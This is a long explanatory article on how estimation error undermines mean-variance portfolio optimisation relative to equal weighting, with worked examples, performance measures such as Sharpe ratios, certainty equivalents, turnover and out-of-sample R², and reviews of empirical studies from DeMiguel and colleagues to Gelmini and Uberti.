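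Using daily data doesn't help the investor with 25 assets estimate mean returns more accurately either. Replacing 120 months with some 2,500 days makes N/T about 21 times smaller, but θ² per day is also about 21 times smaller than θ² per month. Only the errors in the covariances shrink, so the calculation with known covariances is a fair approximation for an investor with plenty of daily data, at least while the covariances are stable.

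The quantities being estimated often aren't stable. Merton regarded the evidence against a constant market variance as overwhelming, but he noted that even simple models can forecast part of the change in it. He wrote that trying to estimate the market's expected return might look like "a fool's errand", but he still attempted it. He recommended, among other things, requiring the estimate to exceed the riskless rate, since investors would otherwise have no reason to hold risky shares. This requirement adds knowledge from outside the data, as the prior does in the Bayesian correction.

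Better forecasting methods have not obviously solved the problem. Bock (2018), in *An updated review of (sub-)optimal diversification models*, attributes the disappointing results of newer portfolio rules to large errors in expected returns. Chen and Cai (2025), in *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market*, forecast cryptocurrency returns with a deep-learning model. Portfolios that used return estimates, including these forecasts, did worse than equal weighting, while most portfolios that used only risk estimates did better. Average returns should be especially hard to estimate for cryptocurrencies because they are extremely volatile.

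### Holding less of the same portfolio

Since the plug-in portfolio takes too much risk, an obvious remedy is to hold less of it and keep the rest in cash. If the investor multiplies every weight by c, the average return changes in proportion to c and the variance in proportion to c². With known covariances, the expected realised value is

cθ²/γ − c²(θ² + N/T)/2γ.

This is highest at

c = θ²/(θ² + N/T),

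where it equals c times the best attainable value. The factor has the same form as the shrinkage factor for a single estimate, with signal in the numerator and signal plus noise in the denominator. In the example with 25 assets it is 0.04/0.248, or 0.16. The investor should hold about a sixth of each plug-in position, which is worth 0.06% a month.

Scaling turns a loss of 1.68% into a small gain. That gain is still less than half that of equal weighting, because scaling only changes how much of the portfolio the investor holds. The mix of assets is unchanged and still has a poor Sharpe ratio of about 0.08. More data improves the mix, and the best scaling reduces the amount of data needed to match equal weighting from 977 months to 352.

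These comparisons assume different amounts of knowledge. The table lists them for the same example, with 25 assets and 120 months of data.

| Rule | What the investor knows without estimating it | Realised value per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal portfolio | all averages and covariances | 0.40% |
| Equal weighting plus cash, best proportion | the equal-weighted portfolio's average and variance | 0.14% |
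| Plug-in rule, best scaling | all covariances and θ | 0.06% |
| Equal weighting plus cash, estimated proportion | the equal-weighted portfolio's variance | 0.06% |
| Plug-in rule, best scaling | the best scaling factor, which depends on θ | 0.05% |
| Cash | nothing | 0 |
| Plug-in rule | all covariances | −1.68% |
| Plug-in rule | nothing | −4.27% |

The second row favours equal weighting. An investor needs no data to give 25 assets equal weights, but the best split between those assets and cash depends on their average return. DeMiguel and colleagues assume that the investor gets this split right, so that bad market timing doesn't distort the comparison. If the investor instead estimates the equal-weighted portfolio's average return from the same 120 months, the portfolio's value falls to 0.06%, about the same as the plug-in rule with the best scaling.

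An investor who holds no cash may do worse still. Suppose the equal-weighted portfolio has a volatility of 5% a month. An investor with a risk aversion of 5 does best by putting 48% of their money in it. Putting in everything gives a risk-adjusted return of −0.03% a month, slightly less than cash but still far better than the unscaled plug-in rule.

The result for the scaled plug-in rule is also too favourable, because the rule uses the true θ, which nobody knows. The Sharpe ratio implied by the estimates is far too high to be a good substitute. Even with known covariances, the estimated θ² averages 0.248, when the true value is 0.04. An investor who puts this estimate into the formula for c will hold each position at more than half its plug-in size instead of a sixth, and end up with about −0.3% a month. Subtracting the known bias of N/T makes the estimate of θ² right on average, but negative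 about three times in ten.

When the investor also estimates the covariances, the best c includes an additional factor that depends only on N and T, not on θ. In the example this factor is 0.60. Kan and Zhou prove that scaling the plug-in positions by this factor alone beats the plug-in rule whatever the true averages and covariances are. It also beats the rule of a Bayesian investor with a diffuse prior (one that treats almost any values as possible), who would hold 77% of the plug-in positions. But the best c is about 0.10, so an investor following either rule would still take far too much risk.

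Kan and Zhou estimate θ² with a formula that corrects for the bias and never gives a negative number. They tested it on simulated returns whose averages and covariances matched those of real US share portfolios, for an investor with a risk aversion of 3. With 25 assets and 120 months of data, the plug-in rule had a realised value of −6.54% a month. Scaling with the estimated θ² raised this to 0.42%, not far from the 0.56% possible if the investor had known θ. With 10 assets, the plug-in rule was worth −1.53% and the scaled rule −0.01%. There was less to gain with 10 assets because the best attainable Sharpe ratio was only about 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the 25 assets.

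Kan and Zhou also improved the mix of assets by adding some of the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance, whose weights don't depend on average returns. An investor who knew the true values would have no use for this portfolio, but it is less exposed to the largest errors. With 120 months of data, the combination was worth 0.60% a month for the 25 assets, which was more than the scaled rule, and −0.05% for the 10 assets, which was slightly less. With 240 months, it beat the scaled rule in both cases.

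## How realised performance is measured

Researchers can only estimate a rule's realised value. They calculate what its portfolios would have earned in the past and summarise the results in a single number, and their choice of measure can affect which rule looks better.

### The rolling-window test

DeMiguel and colleagues use a rolling-window test, in which the researcher refits the rule every month. Suppose there are T = 600 months of returns and the estimation window is M = 120 months. The researcher puts estimates from months 1 to 120 into the rule, holds the resulting portfolio during month 121 and records its return. The next estimates come from months 2 to 121, and so on until the data run out.

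This gives T − M = 480 monthly out-of-sample returns, or forty years' worth. The researcher runs the naive rule over the same months, so both rules are tested in the same market conditions.

The weights change every month, so the test evaluates a procedure rather than a particular portfolio. It reasonably approximates what an investor could have done, as long as the researcher didn't choose the rule or the window length after seeing the results. A researcher who tries many rules and reports the best one needs a further correction. But the test uses only one history. Consecutive windows also share 119 of their 120 months, so one unusual year can distort the rule's positions for a decade.

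Measured performance also depends on how cash is treated. DeMiguel and colleagues rescale the weights on the risky assets to add up to 100%, which keeps the cash decision out of the comparison but can produce absurdly large positions. If the formula puts 41% in one asset, −40% in another and the rest in cash, the risky weights add up to 1%. Rescaling multiplies them by a hundred, to 4,100% and −4,000%.

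### The Sharpe ratio and its standard error

The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of risk, regardless of how much risk the rule takes. This is convenient if the investor can adjust the risk afterwards by borrowing or holding cash. The ratio is misleading when average returns are negative, because more risk then improves it. For example, a rule that loses 1% a month on average has a ratio of −0.2 if its monthly volatility is 5%, but −0.1 if its volatility is 10%.

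If returns are normal and independent from month to month, the standard error of an estimated Sharpe ratio SR is approximately

√((1 + SR²/2)/T),

where T is now the number of out-of-sample returns. The 1 comes from the error in the average return and the SR²/2 from the error in the volatility. For a monthly ratio of 0.15 over 480 months, the standard error is √(1.01125/480), or about 0.046. Nearly all of it comes from the average. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.24, so after forty years the researcher still can't tell a mediocre rule from an excellent one.

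Investors usually quote annual Sharpe ratios, which they get by multiplying the monthly ratio by √12. Lo (2002) warns in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that this conversion is not generally valid, though it works if returns are uncorrelated over time. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous month's, and the correlation fades geometrically after that, yearly returns are more volatile than the conversion implies. A monthly ratio of 0.15 then corresponds to an annual ratio of about 0.43, not 0.52.

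Comparing two rules is easier than measuring one, because both usually rise and fall with the market and much of the noise cancels. The standard test is one that Jobson and Korkie devised in 1981 and Memmel corrected in 2003. It divides the difference between the two Sharpe ratios by its standard error, whose square is

(1/T) × [2(1 − ρ) + (SR_A² + SR_B²)/2 − ρ² SR_A SR_B],

where ρ is the correlation between the returns of rules A and B. Suppose the ratios are 0.15 and 0.10 over 480 months.

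| Correlation between the rules | Standard error of the difference | Test statistic | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.021 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.8 | 0.44 |

The same difference is convincing in the first row but could easily be due to chance in the others. With only 120 months of returns, even two rules whose returns have a correlation of 0.9 would give a P-value of 0.22. Failing to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that two rules are equally good, especially when the optimised portfolio is very different from the equal-weighted one.

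Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, object that the test is not valid when returns have heavier tails than the normal distribution or patterns over time. Financial returns commonly have both, since large movements tend to follow other large movements even when their direction is unpredictable. Ledoit and Wolf propose a *bootstrap*, which builds many artificial histories by drawing random blocks of consecutive months from the actual record, with replacement. Each block keeps the two rules' returns together to preserve their correlation. The spread of results across these histories gives a confidence interval for the difference between the two ratios, and the researcher calls them different only if the interval excludes zero. With heavy tails or time patterns, this interval is typically somewhat wider than one that relies on the normal distribution.

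### The certainty-equivalent return

Unlike the Sharpe ratio, the certainty-equivalent return falls when a rule takes too much risk for the investor, and it also falls when a rule takes too little. The price is that the answer depends on the investor's risk aversion, γ. A portfolio with an average excess return of 0.75% a month and a volatility of 5% is worth

- 0.63% a month at γ = 1
- 0.38% at γ = 3
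- 0.13% at γ = 5
- −0.50% at γ = 10.

The ranking of two rules can also change with risk aversion, γ. If another rule earns 1% a month with a volatility of 7%, investors with γ below about 2.1 prefer it and everyone else prefers the first. In general, investors prefer the riskier rule when their γ is less than twice the difference in average returns divided by the difference in variances. DeMiguel and colleagues use γ = 1 for their main results, which penalises risk only lightly, but they also report results for other values.

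Certainty equivalents are at least as noisy as Sharpe ratios. For the portfolio above, the standard error over 480 months is about 0.23 percentage points at γ = 5, almost twice the estimate. For two rules with volatilities of 5% and a correlation of 0.9 between them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.10 percentage points a month. One rule would have to beat the other by about 2.4% a year for forty years for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. DeMiguel and colleagues test such differences with a formula that assumes normal, independent returns, so Ledoit and Wolf's objection applies to these tests too.

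### Turnover and the break-even trading cost

A rule that trades heavily can look good before costs and bad after them. Turnover measures the trading as

(1/(T − M)) × Σ_t Σ_j |w_{j,t+1} − w_{j,t+}|,

where w_{j,t+} is the weight of asset j just before the investor rebalances, w_{j,t+1} is the new weight, and T is once again the full length of the data. The formula adds up the absolute changes over all assets and averages them over the months.

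Even equal weighting requires some trading, because prices move. Suppose an investor starts with half the money in each of two assets, and the first rises by 10% while the second stays flat. The weights drift to 52.4% and 47.6%. To restore equal weights, the investor sells an amount of the first asset worth 2.4% of the portfolio and buys the same amount of the second, for a turnover of 4.8%. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeats DeMiguel and colleagues' tests with data up to 2023 and reports a turnover of about 2% a month for equal weighting.

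If trading costs c per dollar traded, a rule loses c times its turnover each month. The *break-even trading cost* is the value of c at which two rules do equally well:

(certainty equivalent of A − certainty equivalent of B) / (turnover of A − turnover of B),

with both certainty equivalents measured before costs. This treats costs as a steady drain that leaves the variance unchanged. Suppose an optimised portfolio has a certainty equivalent of 0.60% a month and a turnover of 1, while equal weighting has 0.45% and 0.02. The break-even cost is 0.15%/0.98, or about 0.15% of each trade. Gelmini and Uberti charge 0.5%, as DeMiguel and colleagues did. At that cost the optimised portfolio is worth 0.10% and equal weighting 0.44%. This bears on a dispute about the original tests. Kirby and Ostdiek, who reexamined them, find that mean-variance optimisation often beats equal weighting, but that turnover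 can erode the advantage once trading is costly.

Turnover doesn't depend on whether the trades were good. “A single cost per dollar” is also a simplification, since small companies' shares cost more to trade than large ones' and big orders move prices. Average turnover is also sensitive to a few extreme months. For the plug-in rule on a set of international share indexes, Gelmini and Uberti report an average monthly turnover of 787 times the investor's wealth with a rolling 120-month window, but about half the investor's wealth with a window that keeps all the old data. A few months in which the weights summed to nearly zero before rescaling could explain the gap.

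### Out-of-sample R²

The measures so far apply to portfolios. Researchers who study market timing often judge the forecasts directly, using

out-of-sample R² = 1 − Σ(r_t − f_t)² / Σ(r_t − r̄_t)²,

where r_t is the market's excess return in month t, f_t is the forecast, and r̄_t is the average of all earlier returns. Forecasts that are no better than the historical average get zero. A value of 0.5% means that they reduced the squared error by one part in two hundred, which sounds negligible.

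Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, argue that such small explanatory power still matters to mean-variance investors. They compare it with the squared Sharpe ratio of the market. Let S be the market's Sharpe ratio and suppose the investor knows the true relationship between the signal and returns. An investor who ignores the signal holds a constant position and earns S²/γ above cash on average. One who uses it holds more when the forecast is high and less when it is low, and earns

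(S² + R²) / (γ(1 − R²)).

When R² is small, the forecast raises the average excess return by a proportion of roughly R²/S², where S is the Sharpe ratio. With a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15, S² is 2.25%, so an R² of 0.5% raises the average excess return by about 22%. For an investor with a risk aversion of 5, that is a rise from 0.45% to 0.55% a month. About half of the increase compensates for extra risk, so the certainty equivalent rises by about 0.05% a month, or 0.6% a year, before trading costs. If the market's volatility is 5% a month, the investor can achieve this without extreme positions, mostly keeping between 30% and 90% of their wealth in the market.

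Estimates from real data are sometimes larger. *Forecasting Stock Market Returns* (Ferreira and Santa-Clara, 2008) reports a monthly R² of nearly 1.6% and a certainty-equivalent gain of up to 2.3% a year.

Out-of-sample R² is extremely noisy. When the true R² is small, the standard error over T months is about 2√(R²/T), so a true R² of 0.5% measured over 480 months has a standard error of 0.65%. Even an investor who knew the exact relationship would see a negative out-of-sample R² over forty years about one time in five. An earlier version of Campbell and Thompson's *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* also says that a variable that genuinely predicts returns, with a stable coefficient, is quite likely to do badly out of sample for an extended period.

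Investors don't know the coefficient, which lowers R² further. In Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, a simple model of returns gives a rule of thumb for the size of the penalty. If the investor estimates the coefficient from t months of data,

expected out-of-sample R² ≈ true R² − 1/t.

With twenty years of monthly data, 1/t is 0.42%, so a signal needs a true R² above 0.42% for its expected out-of-sample R² to be positive. Guo and Wachter estimate that the 46 published predictors they study have an average true R² of about 0.14%. The samples average 500 months, so 1/t is about 0.20%. The average out-of-sample R² should therefore be slightly negative even if every predictor is genuine.

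Guo and Wachter's explanation is that a good R² requires the investor to know more than is needed to make a profit. The coefficient in a regression of returns on a signal equals the average return of a portfolio that holds more of the market when the signal is above its mean and shorts the market when it is below. The investor has to know this average return to forecast well, which is difficult because average returns are very hard to estimate, but only has to know which way to trade to make money. Suppose the forecast is 3%, the neutral forecast is zero and the market returns 1%. The forecast's squared error is four times that of the neutral one, but an investor who bought because of it made a profit. In Guo and Wachter's model, errors in the coefficient hardly reduce the average profit, because they are unrelated to the unexpected part of next month's return.

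Errors in the coefficient still add risk, though, as they do in the plug-in portfolio. If an investor with a known variance plugs the forecasts straight into the formula for the best position, the gain in certainty equivalent over using the historical average is about

out-of-sample R² / 2γ.

A negative R² is therefore a good reason not to use the forecasts unadjusted, but the signal may still be useful if the investor trades on it more cautiously. Suppose the true R² is 0.30% and the investor has 240 months of data. The expected out-of-sample R² is −0.12%, but it rises to +0.13% if the investor multiplies the estimated coefficient by 0.42, the best factor in this case. This is the same remedy as holding a fraction of the plug-in portfolio, and it has the same weakness, since the best factor depends on the unknown true R².

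Guo and Wachter avoid the problem by fixing the amount of risk in advance. Their portfolios use past data to choose the direction of the trade and to target a constant volatility, but not to forecast the size of the return. They judge a signal by the portfolio's *alpha*, its average return beyond what its market exposure explains, and find that most of the 46 predictors would have been useful to investors. Alpha is also noisy, because it is an average return.

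### Regret

Another measure is regret, the loss relative to the best action. Decision theorists and machine-learning researchers use two versions of it, which differ in what counts as the best action.

*Regret under the true model* compares the rule with the action that someone who knew the true model would choose. Kan and Zhou's expected loss is an example. In the earlier example with 25 assets and known covariances, the plug-in rule had a regret of 2.08 points a month, compared with 0.26 for equal weighting plus cash. The shortfall is the difference between the two regrets. The best portfolio's value cancels in that subtraction, so a researcher can estimate the shortfall without knowing the best portfolio.

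*Regret in hindsight* requires no model. It compares the rule's total reward over a period with that of the single fixed action that turned out best:

regret = max_a Σ_t u_t(a) − Σ_t u_t(a_t),

where u_t(a) is the reward of action a in period t and a_t is the action the rule took. Machine-learning researchers use it because they can prove limits on it without assuming that the environment is stable or random. For instance, when there are N actions with rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner sees every action's reward after each period, a simple method that gradually shifts weight towards the actions that have done well has an expected regret of at most √(T ln N / 2). For ten actions and 480 periods, that is about 0.05 per period. The limit per period shrinks towards zero as T grows. It is a guarantee relative to the best fixed action, however, and all the fixed actions may be bad.

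Hindsight also makes the standard too high when rewards are noisy. Suppose ten independent assets have the same true average return and a volatility of 5% a month. Over 120 months, the luckiest of them will beat the group's average by about 0.7% a month. An investor who split the money equally has that much regret, although no one could have expected to earn more by choosing differently. Here the optimizer's curse inflates the benchmark instead of the forecast. DeMiguel and colleagues use a similar benchmark to gauge estimation error, comparing a rule's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio with that of the best portfolio fitted to the entire history, so part of the gap they measure is luck that no rule could have captured.

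### Two measures, two winners

Gelmini and Uberti's tables include a case in which the Sharpe ratio and the certainty equivalent rank two rules differently. On a dataset of 24 US share portfolios and factors, the plug-in rule had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal weighting, but its certainty equivalent at γ = 1 was 0.34%, compared with 0.80%. This may be because the plug-in portfolio took too little risk for an investor with such low risk aversion. The figures need caution, because the paper describes them as net of trading costs, yet the rule's reported turnover of 7.15 would cost about 3.6% a month at the stated rate, which is hard to reconcile with a result this good.

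A constructed example shows the opposite problem. Suppose rule A is equal weighting and rule B is an optimised portfolio. The table gives the true averages and volatilities, there are no trading costs, and the investor's risk aversion is 5.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess return per month | 0.75% | 3.00% |
| Volatility per month | 5% | 15% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Certainty equivalent as it stands | 0.13% | −2.63% |
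| Certainty equivalent with the best share in cash | 0.23% | 0.40% |

B has a higher Sharpe ratio than A but a much lower certainty equivalent. An investor who has to put everything into one of the two should choose A, because B is far too risky. An investor who can also hold cash should put about 27% of the money in B and the rest in cash, which is better than any mixture of A and cash.

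## Optimised portfolios tested against equal weighting

According to the formulas above, the plug-in rule should usually lose to equal weighting when an investor has ten years of data on a few dozen assets. But those formulas assume normally distributed returns with unchanging averages, and they leave out most of the rules designed to cope with estimation error. DeMiguel and colleagues compared fourteen of these rules with 1/N on seven datasets of real returns, using windows of 60 and 120 months and three measures: the Sharpe ratio, the certainty-equivalent return and turnover.

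Each of these datasets has between 3 and 24 assets, which are themselves portfolios, such as US stock market sectors or national share indexes. The figures below come from the June 2006 draft and the 120-month window (the shorter window gave similar results). DeMiguel and colleagues revised some figures for the 2009 article but still concluded that no rule was consistently better than 1/N in Sharpe ratio, certainty equivalent or turnover.

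The results for the sectors of the S&P 500 are typical. Fitted to the whole history, the plug-in portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.385, about twice the 0.188 of equal weighting. Out of sample, its ratio was 0.079, less than half that of equal weighting. Luck inflated the in-sample ratio, which explains part of the drop but not why the portfolio also did worse than equal weighting.

In the dataset of country indexes, the plug-in weight on the world index ranged from −148,195% to +116,828%, which no investor could hold. Weights this extreme come from rescaling risky-asset weights that sum to nearly zero.

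Optimisation did comparatively well on the dataset that contains only the US market, the small-minus-large portfolio and the cheap-minus-expensive portfolio. The plug-in rule's certainty equivalent there was slightly above that of equal weighting. DeMiguel and colleagues attribute this to the small number of assets. With three assets, the investor has to estimate nine numbers (three averages and six variances and covariances), compared with 324 for 24 assets. An equal split is also less likely to be close to the best one when there are few assets.

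The success didn't last when Gelmini and Uberti repeated the test on the same three assets with data from 1982 to 2023. The plug-in rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.124, compared with 0.152 for equal weighting. The rule's certainty equivalent was −66% a month. Together with its Sharpe ratio, that implies a volatility of nearly 130% a month, so extreme weights can occur even with three assets.

### Shrinking the estimated averages

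The Bayes-Stein rule moves every asset's average return towards a common value. In the version DeMiguel and colleagues tested, that value is the average return of the estimated minimum-variance portfolio, the mix of assets that seems to have the lowest risk. The data determine how far the averages move, which ranged from 31% of the distance in one dataset to 66% in another.

This isn't enough for the two assets with a correlation of 0.99. The investor estimates their average returns at 9% and 8%, so the common value is 8.5%. Moving both estimates halfway there gives 8.75% and 8.25%, and the formula then gives weights of 343% and −243% instead of 635% and −535%. To avoid a short position, the investor would have to move the estimates more than 91% of the way to the common value.

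The Bayes-Stein rule had a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N only on the three-asset dataset, and that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.25). DeMiguel and colleagues found that the rule's weights were still much closer to the plug-in weights than to the weights that would have been best in hindsight.

A more elaborate rule gets its prior from a theory of asset prices. According to the capital asset pricing model, for example, an asset's expected return above the risk-free rate is proportional to its *beta*, which measures how much it moves with the market. An investor who fully believed the model would ignore any differences in the assets' past average returns that beta didn't explain. DeMiguel and colleagues assumed 50% confidence in a model of this kind. The rule did better than Bayes-Stein on four of the six datasets for which they reported results, but worse than 1/N on all six,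 significantly so on three. Other levels of confidence gave similar results.

### Ignoring average returns

If the main difficulty is estimating average returns, the investor can leave them out and hold the estimated minimum-variance portfolio. This made the weights less extreme, with the weight on the world index now ranging from −140% to +124%. The rule had a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N on four of the six datasets, but the difference was significant on only one.

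Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive formulas that help explain the improvement. They work out how much of its true Sharpe ratio a portfolio keeps when the investor has to estimate the weights, in the limit where both the number of assets N and the number of months T are large. The minimum-variance portfolio keeps a fraction

√(1 − N/T)

of its own true Sharpe ratio. The plug-in portfolio keeps a fraction

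√((1 − N/T) / (1 + N/(Tθ²)))

of the best attainable Sharpe ratio θ. With 25 assets, 120 months and a θ of 0.20, the fractions are 89% and 36%. The minimum-variance portfolio is therefore the better choice if its true Sharpe ratio is more than about 40% of the best attainable one.

That condition can fail, because a portfolio with the lowest possible risk may also have a very low return. In Gelmini and Uberti's data, the minimum-variance portfolio of 24 assets had a Sharpe ratio of −0.33 after trading costs. It lost only about 0.14% a month, but its volatility was so low, at roughly 0.4%, that even this small loss made the ratio strongly negative.

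### Banning short sales

Another remedy is to forbid negative weights. DeMiguel and colleagues show that this is a form of shrinkage, because it produces the same portfolio as raising the estimated returns of the assets the investor would otherwise have shorted and then optimising without the ban.

In the example with the two similar assets, the formula shorts the second asset because its estimated return of 8% is less than 0.99 × 9%, or 8.91%. Under a ban on shorting, the investor holds none of it, just as if its estimate had been raised to 8.91%. Both assets truly return 8%, so the higher estimate is further from the truth, but the false gap between the two estimates falls from 1 percentage point to 0.09.

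For the minimum-variance portfolio, a ban on short sales limits the effect of errors in the estimated risks instead. That portfolio shorts assets that seem to move strongly with the others, and sometimes the apparent connection is an estimation error. DeMiguel and colleagues cite Jagannathan and Ma, who showed that banning short sales has a similar effect to shrinking the estimated covariances, and that simple covariance estimates combined with a ban did almost as well as much more sophisticated ones.

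Banning short selling helped the plug-in rule, but not reliably. The constrained rule had a lower Sharpe ratio than 1/N on four datasets, and the difference was significant on two of them. But it had a higher certainty equivalent than 1/N, 0.90% a month compared with 0.73% (P = 0.03), on the dataset of the market plus 20 portfolios of shares grouped by company size and price-to-book ratio.

Combining the ban with the minimum-variance rule worked better, as did a stricter version that gives every asset at least half its equal share, or at least 5% each with ten assets. DeMiguel and colleagues chose this minimum arbitrarily, as a midpoint between the constrained minimum-variance portfolio and equal weighting.

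### Mixing rules

An investor can also shrink the weights directly by mixing two portfolios. Kan and Zhou's mixture of the plug-in and minimum-variance portfolios did well in their simulations. On real data, it beat 1/N on only one dataset, which had three assets, and the difference was not significant.

Tu and Zhou, in a 2011 article called *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, mix an optimised portfolio with equal weighting. (A rabbi in the Talmud advises dividing one's wealth equally between land, merchandise and ready money.) Equal weighting has the wrong weights but no noise, whereas the plug-in portfolio has the right weights on average but a lot of noise. Suppose equal weighting's loss relative to the best portfolio is B and the plug-in rule's expected loss is V. If the investor knows the covariances, a mixture with a fraction c in the plug-in portfolio has an expected loss of

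(1 − c)²B + c²V.

This loss is lowest at c = B/(B + V), where it is smaller than both B and V. In the earlier example with 25 assets and 120 months, B is 0.26 percentage points a month and V is 2.08. The best mixture therefore has 11% in the plug-in portfolio and the rest in the equal-weighted one, each including its own best holding of cash. It is worth 0.17% a month, compared with 0.14% for equal weighting and −1.68% for the plug-in rule. The gain over equal weighting is small, and the investor can get it only by estimating B, which requires an estimate of how good the best portfolio is.

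DeMiguel and colleagues tried a mixture of 1/N and the minimum-variance portfolio, which makes almost no use of average returns, and it was among the better rules. The table gives counts of results from the 2006 draft for the six datasets that the draft reports separately.

| Rule | Higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N | Significantly higher |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-Stein | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| Prior from an asset-pricing model | 0 | 0 |
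| Estimates from a model with unobserved factors | 0 | 0 |
| Market portfolio | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum variance | 4 | 1 |
| Plug-in, no short sales | 2 | 1 |
| Bayes-Stein, no short sales | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum variance, no short sales | 4 | 1 |
| Minimum variance, at least half the equal share in each asset | 4 | 1 |
| Plug-in and minimum variance mixed | 1 | 0 |
| 1/N and minimum variance mixed | 4 | 1 |

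All six significant wins come from two datasets that contain the same twenty portfolios of US shares, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. But the four rules that beat 1/N on most datasets all ignore average returns, and the lack of significance doesn't prove that these rules are no better than 1/N.

### Was the test unfair to optimisation?

*It's All in the Timing* (Kirby and Ostdiek, 2012) argues that optimised portfolios did poorly largely because the test concentrates on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. The test rescales the weights on risky assets to sum to 100%, so the estimates determine the portfolio's target return.

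Suppose the estimated returns of two assets are 1% and 0.5% a month, and rescaling produces weights of 4,100% and −4,000%. The portfolio has an estimated return of 21% a month and enormous risk. An investor who aimed for 0.75%, the estimated return of an equal split, would hold the equal split. With more than two assets, many portfolios have the same estimated return as an equal split, and the investor can use the optimiser to look for the least risky one. This is a much more sensible use of optimisation than the one tested.

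Rescaling the weights to add up to 100% also cancels any remedy that works by holding less of every asset. An investor who cuts every plug-in position to a sixth ends up with the original portfolio after rescaling. DeMiguel and colleagues repeated their tests with cash included and report similar qualitative results. This addresses the objection about holding less, but not the broader one that a sensible investor would have aimed lower.

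Because trading costs can erode the gains from optimisation, Kirby and Ostdiek propose two rules that require little trading. *Volatility timing*, in its simplest form, makes each asset's weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is its estimated volatility. Two assets with monthly volatilities of 4% and 6% would get weights of 69% and 31%. *Reward-to-risk timing* makes the weights proportional to estimated average return divided by σ² and excludes assets whose estimated return is negative. Neither rule uses correlations or allows short sales.

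In the example with the two similar assets, estimated returns of 9% and 8% lead to reward-to-risk weights of 53% and 47%, so the mistake that produced the 635% position now has little effect. If the investor also estimates the volatilities at 20% and 21%, volatility timing gives weights of 52% and 48%. Kirby and Ostdiek report that both rules beat 1/N even when trading costs are high.

Volatility timing leaves out correlations, so its model has the wrong form. Given nine bank shares and one utility, it may put nearly everything in banks. Equal weighting has the same weakness, so this is no reason to prefer it. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) argues that rules using volatilities but not correlations probably offer a good compromise between using some information and avoiding too much estimation error.

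Other risk-based rules use correlations but ignore average returns. *Equal risk contribution*, for example, chooses the weights so that every asset accounts for the same share of the portfolio's volatility. With two assets, the weights are inversely proportional to their volatilities, so volatilities of 4% and 6% give a 60/40 split. Most risk-based rules also beat equal weighting in Chen and Cai's cryptocurrency study.

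### Winners on a few datasets

After 2009 many researchers reported rules that beat 1/N, usually on a few datasets. Li (2016) suspected that the choice of data explained much of this success and tested thirteen such rules in *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive*.

On 25 standard portfolios grouped by company size and price relative to book value, all thirteen rules had higher Sharpe ratios and certainty equivalents than 1/N. Li then formed 6,000 datasets by drawing individual US shares at random. No rule beat 1/N significantly on more than 10% of these datasets, and on average most did significantly worse. The result held for different levels of risk aversion, rolling and growing windows, and other ways of drawing the shares.

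The original wins may still be real. Investors can buy portfolios of small or cheap companies, and optimisation may work better on them because their average returns differ more consistently and they carry less noise from individual shares. But a rule that beats equal weighting on such portfolios may not beat it on other assets. The 6,000 datasets also provide less evidence than 6,000 independent ones would, because they all draw on the same pool of shares.

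Li's working paper also tests a strategy that uses past average returns, volatilities and correlations to predict whether a mean-variance rule or 1/N will do better, and switches between them accordingly. For all thirteen rules, switching significantly outperformed both the original rule and 1/N. But Li devised the strategy and tested it on the same collection of datasets, so it would be good to see it succeed on data chosen by someone else.

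### Results with data up to 2023

Gelmini and Uberti updated the original datasets and added equal risk contribution to the rules. The table gives some of the monthly Sharpe ratios they report for a 120-month window, after costs of 0.5% per trade. A plus or minus sign marks results significantly better or worse than 1/N at the 5% level.

| Rule | US sectors (11 assets) | US industries (11) | Countries (9) | Market, size and value (3) | Size/value groups and market (21) | Size/value groups and four factors (24) |
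|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N | 0.219 | 0.221 | 0.092 | 0.152 | 0.189 | 0.194 |
| Plug-in | 0.140 | 0.065 − | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.263 | 0.422 + |
| Plug-in, no short sales | 0.248 | 0.138 − | 0.134 | 0.163 | 0.219 | 0.217 |
| Minimum variance | 0.184 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.067 − | 0.299 + | −0.334 − |
| Minimum variance, no short sales | 0.191 | 0.239 | 0.125 + | 0.073 − | 0.220 | 0.143 |
| 1/N and minimum variance mixed | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.149 + | 0.083 − | 0.286 + | −0.327 − |
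| Equal risk contribution | 0.219 | 0.231 + | 0.096 | 0.125 − | 0.196 + | 0.237 + |

More rules beat 1/N than in the original study, but none did so on every dataset. The P-values seem to be one-sided, because nearly identical Sharpe ratios get a value close to 0.5, and this makes significance easier to reach. The plug-in rule's excellent result on the dataset of 24 assets is also doubtful, for the reason given earlier.

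Equal risk contribution beat 1/N by a statistically significant margin most often, but the margins were small. On the dataset with 21 assets, its Sharpe ratio was 0.196, compared with 0.189 for 1/N, a difference an investor would barely notice. The difference is statistically significant only because the two portfolios are so similar that their returns move almost together.

Gelmini and Uberti attribute the larger number of winners to higher market volatility since the original study. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because if volatility rises and average returns stay the same, every Sharpe ratio falls. There is then less to gain from optimising, while the noise term N/T is unchanged. Likewise, in Li's calculations, doubling all volatilities cuts the loss from using 1/N instead of the true best portfolio to a quarter of its size. Perhaps the later period had larger or more persistent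 differences between assets, which optimisation could exploit, but the Sharpe ratios alone can't show this.

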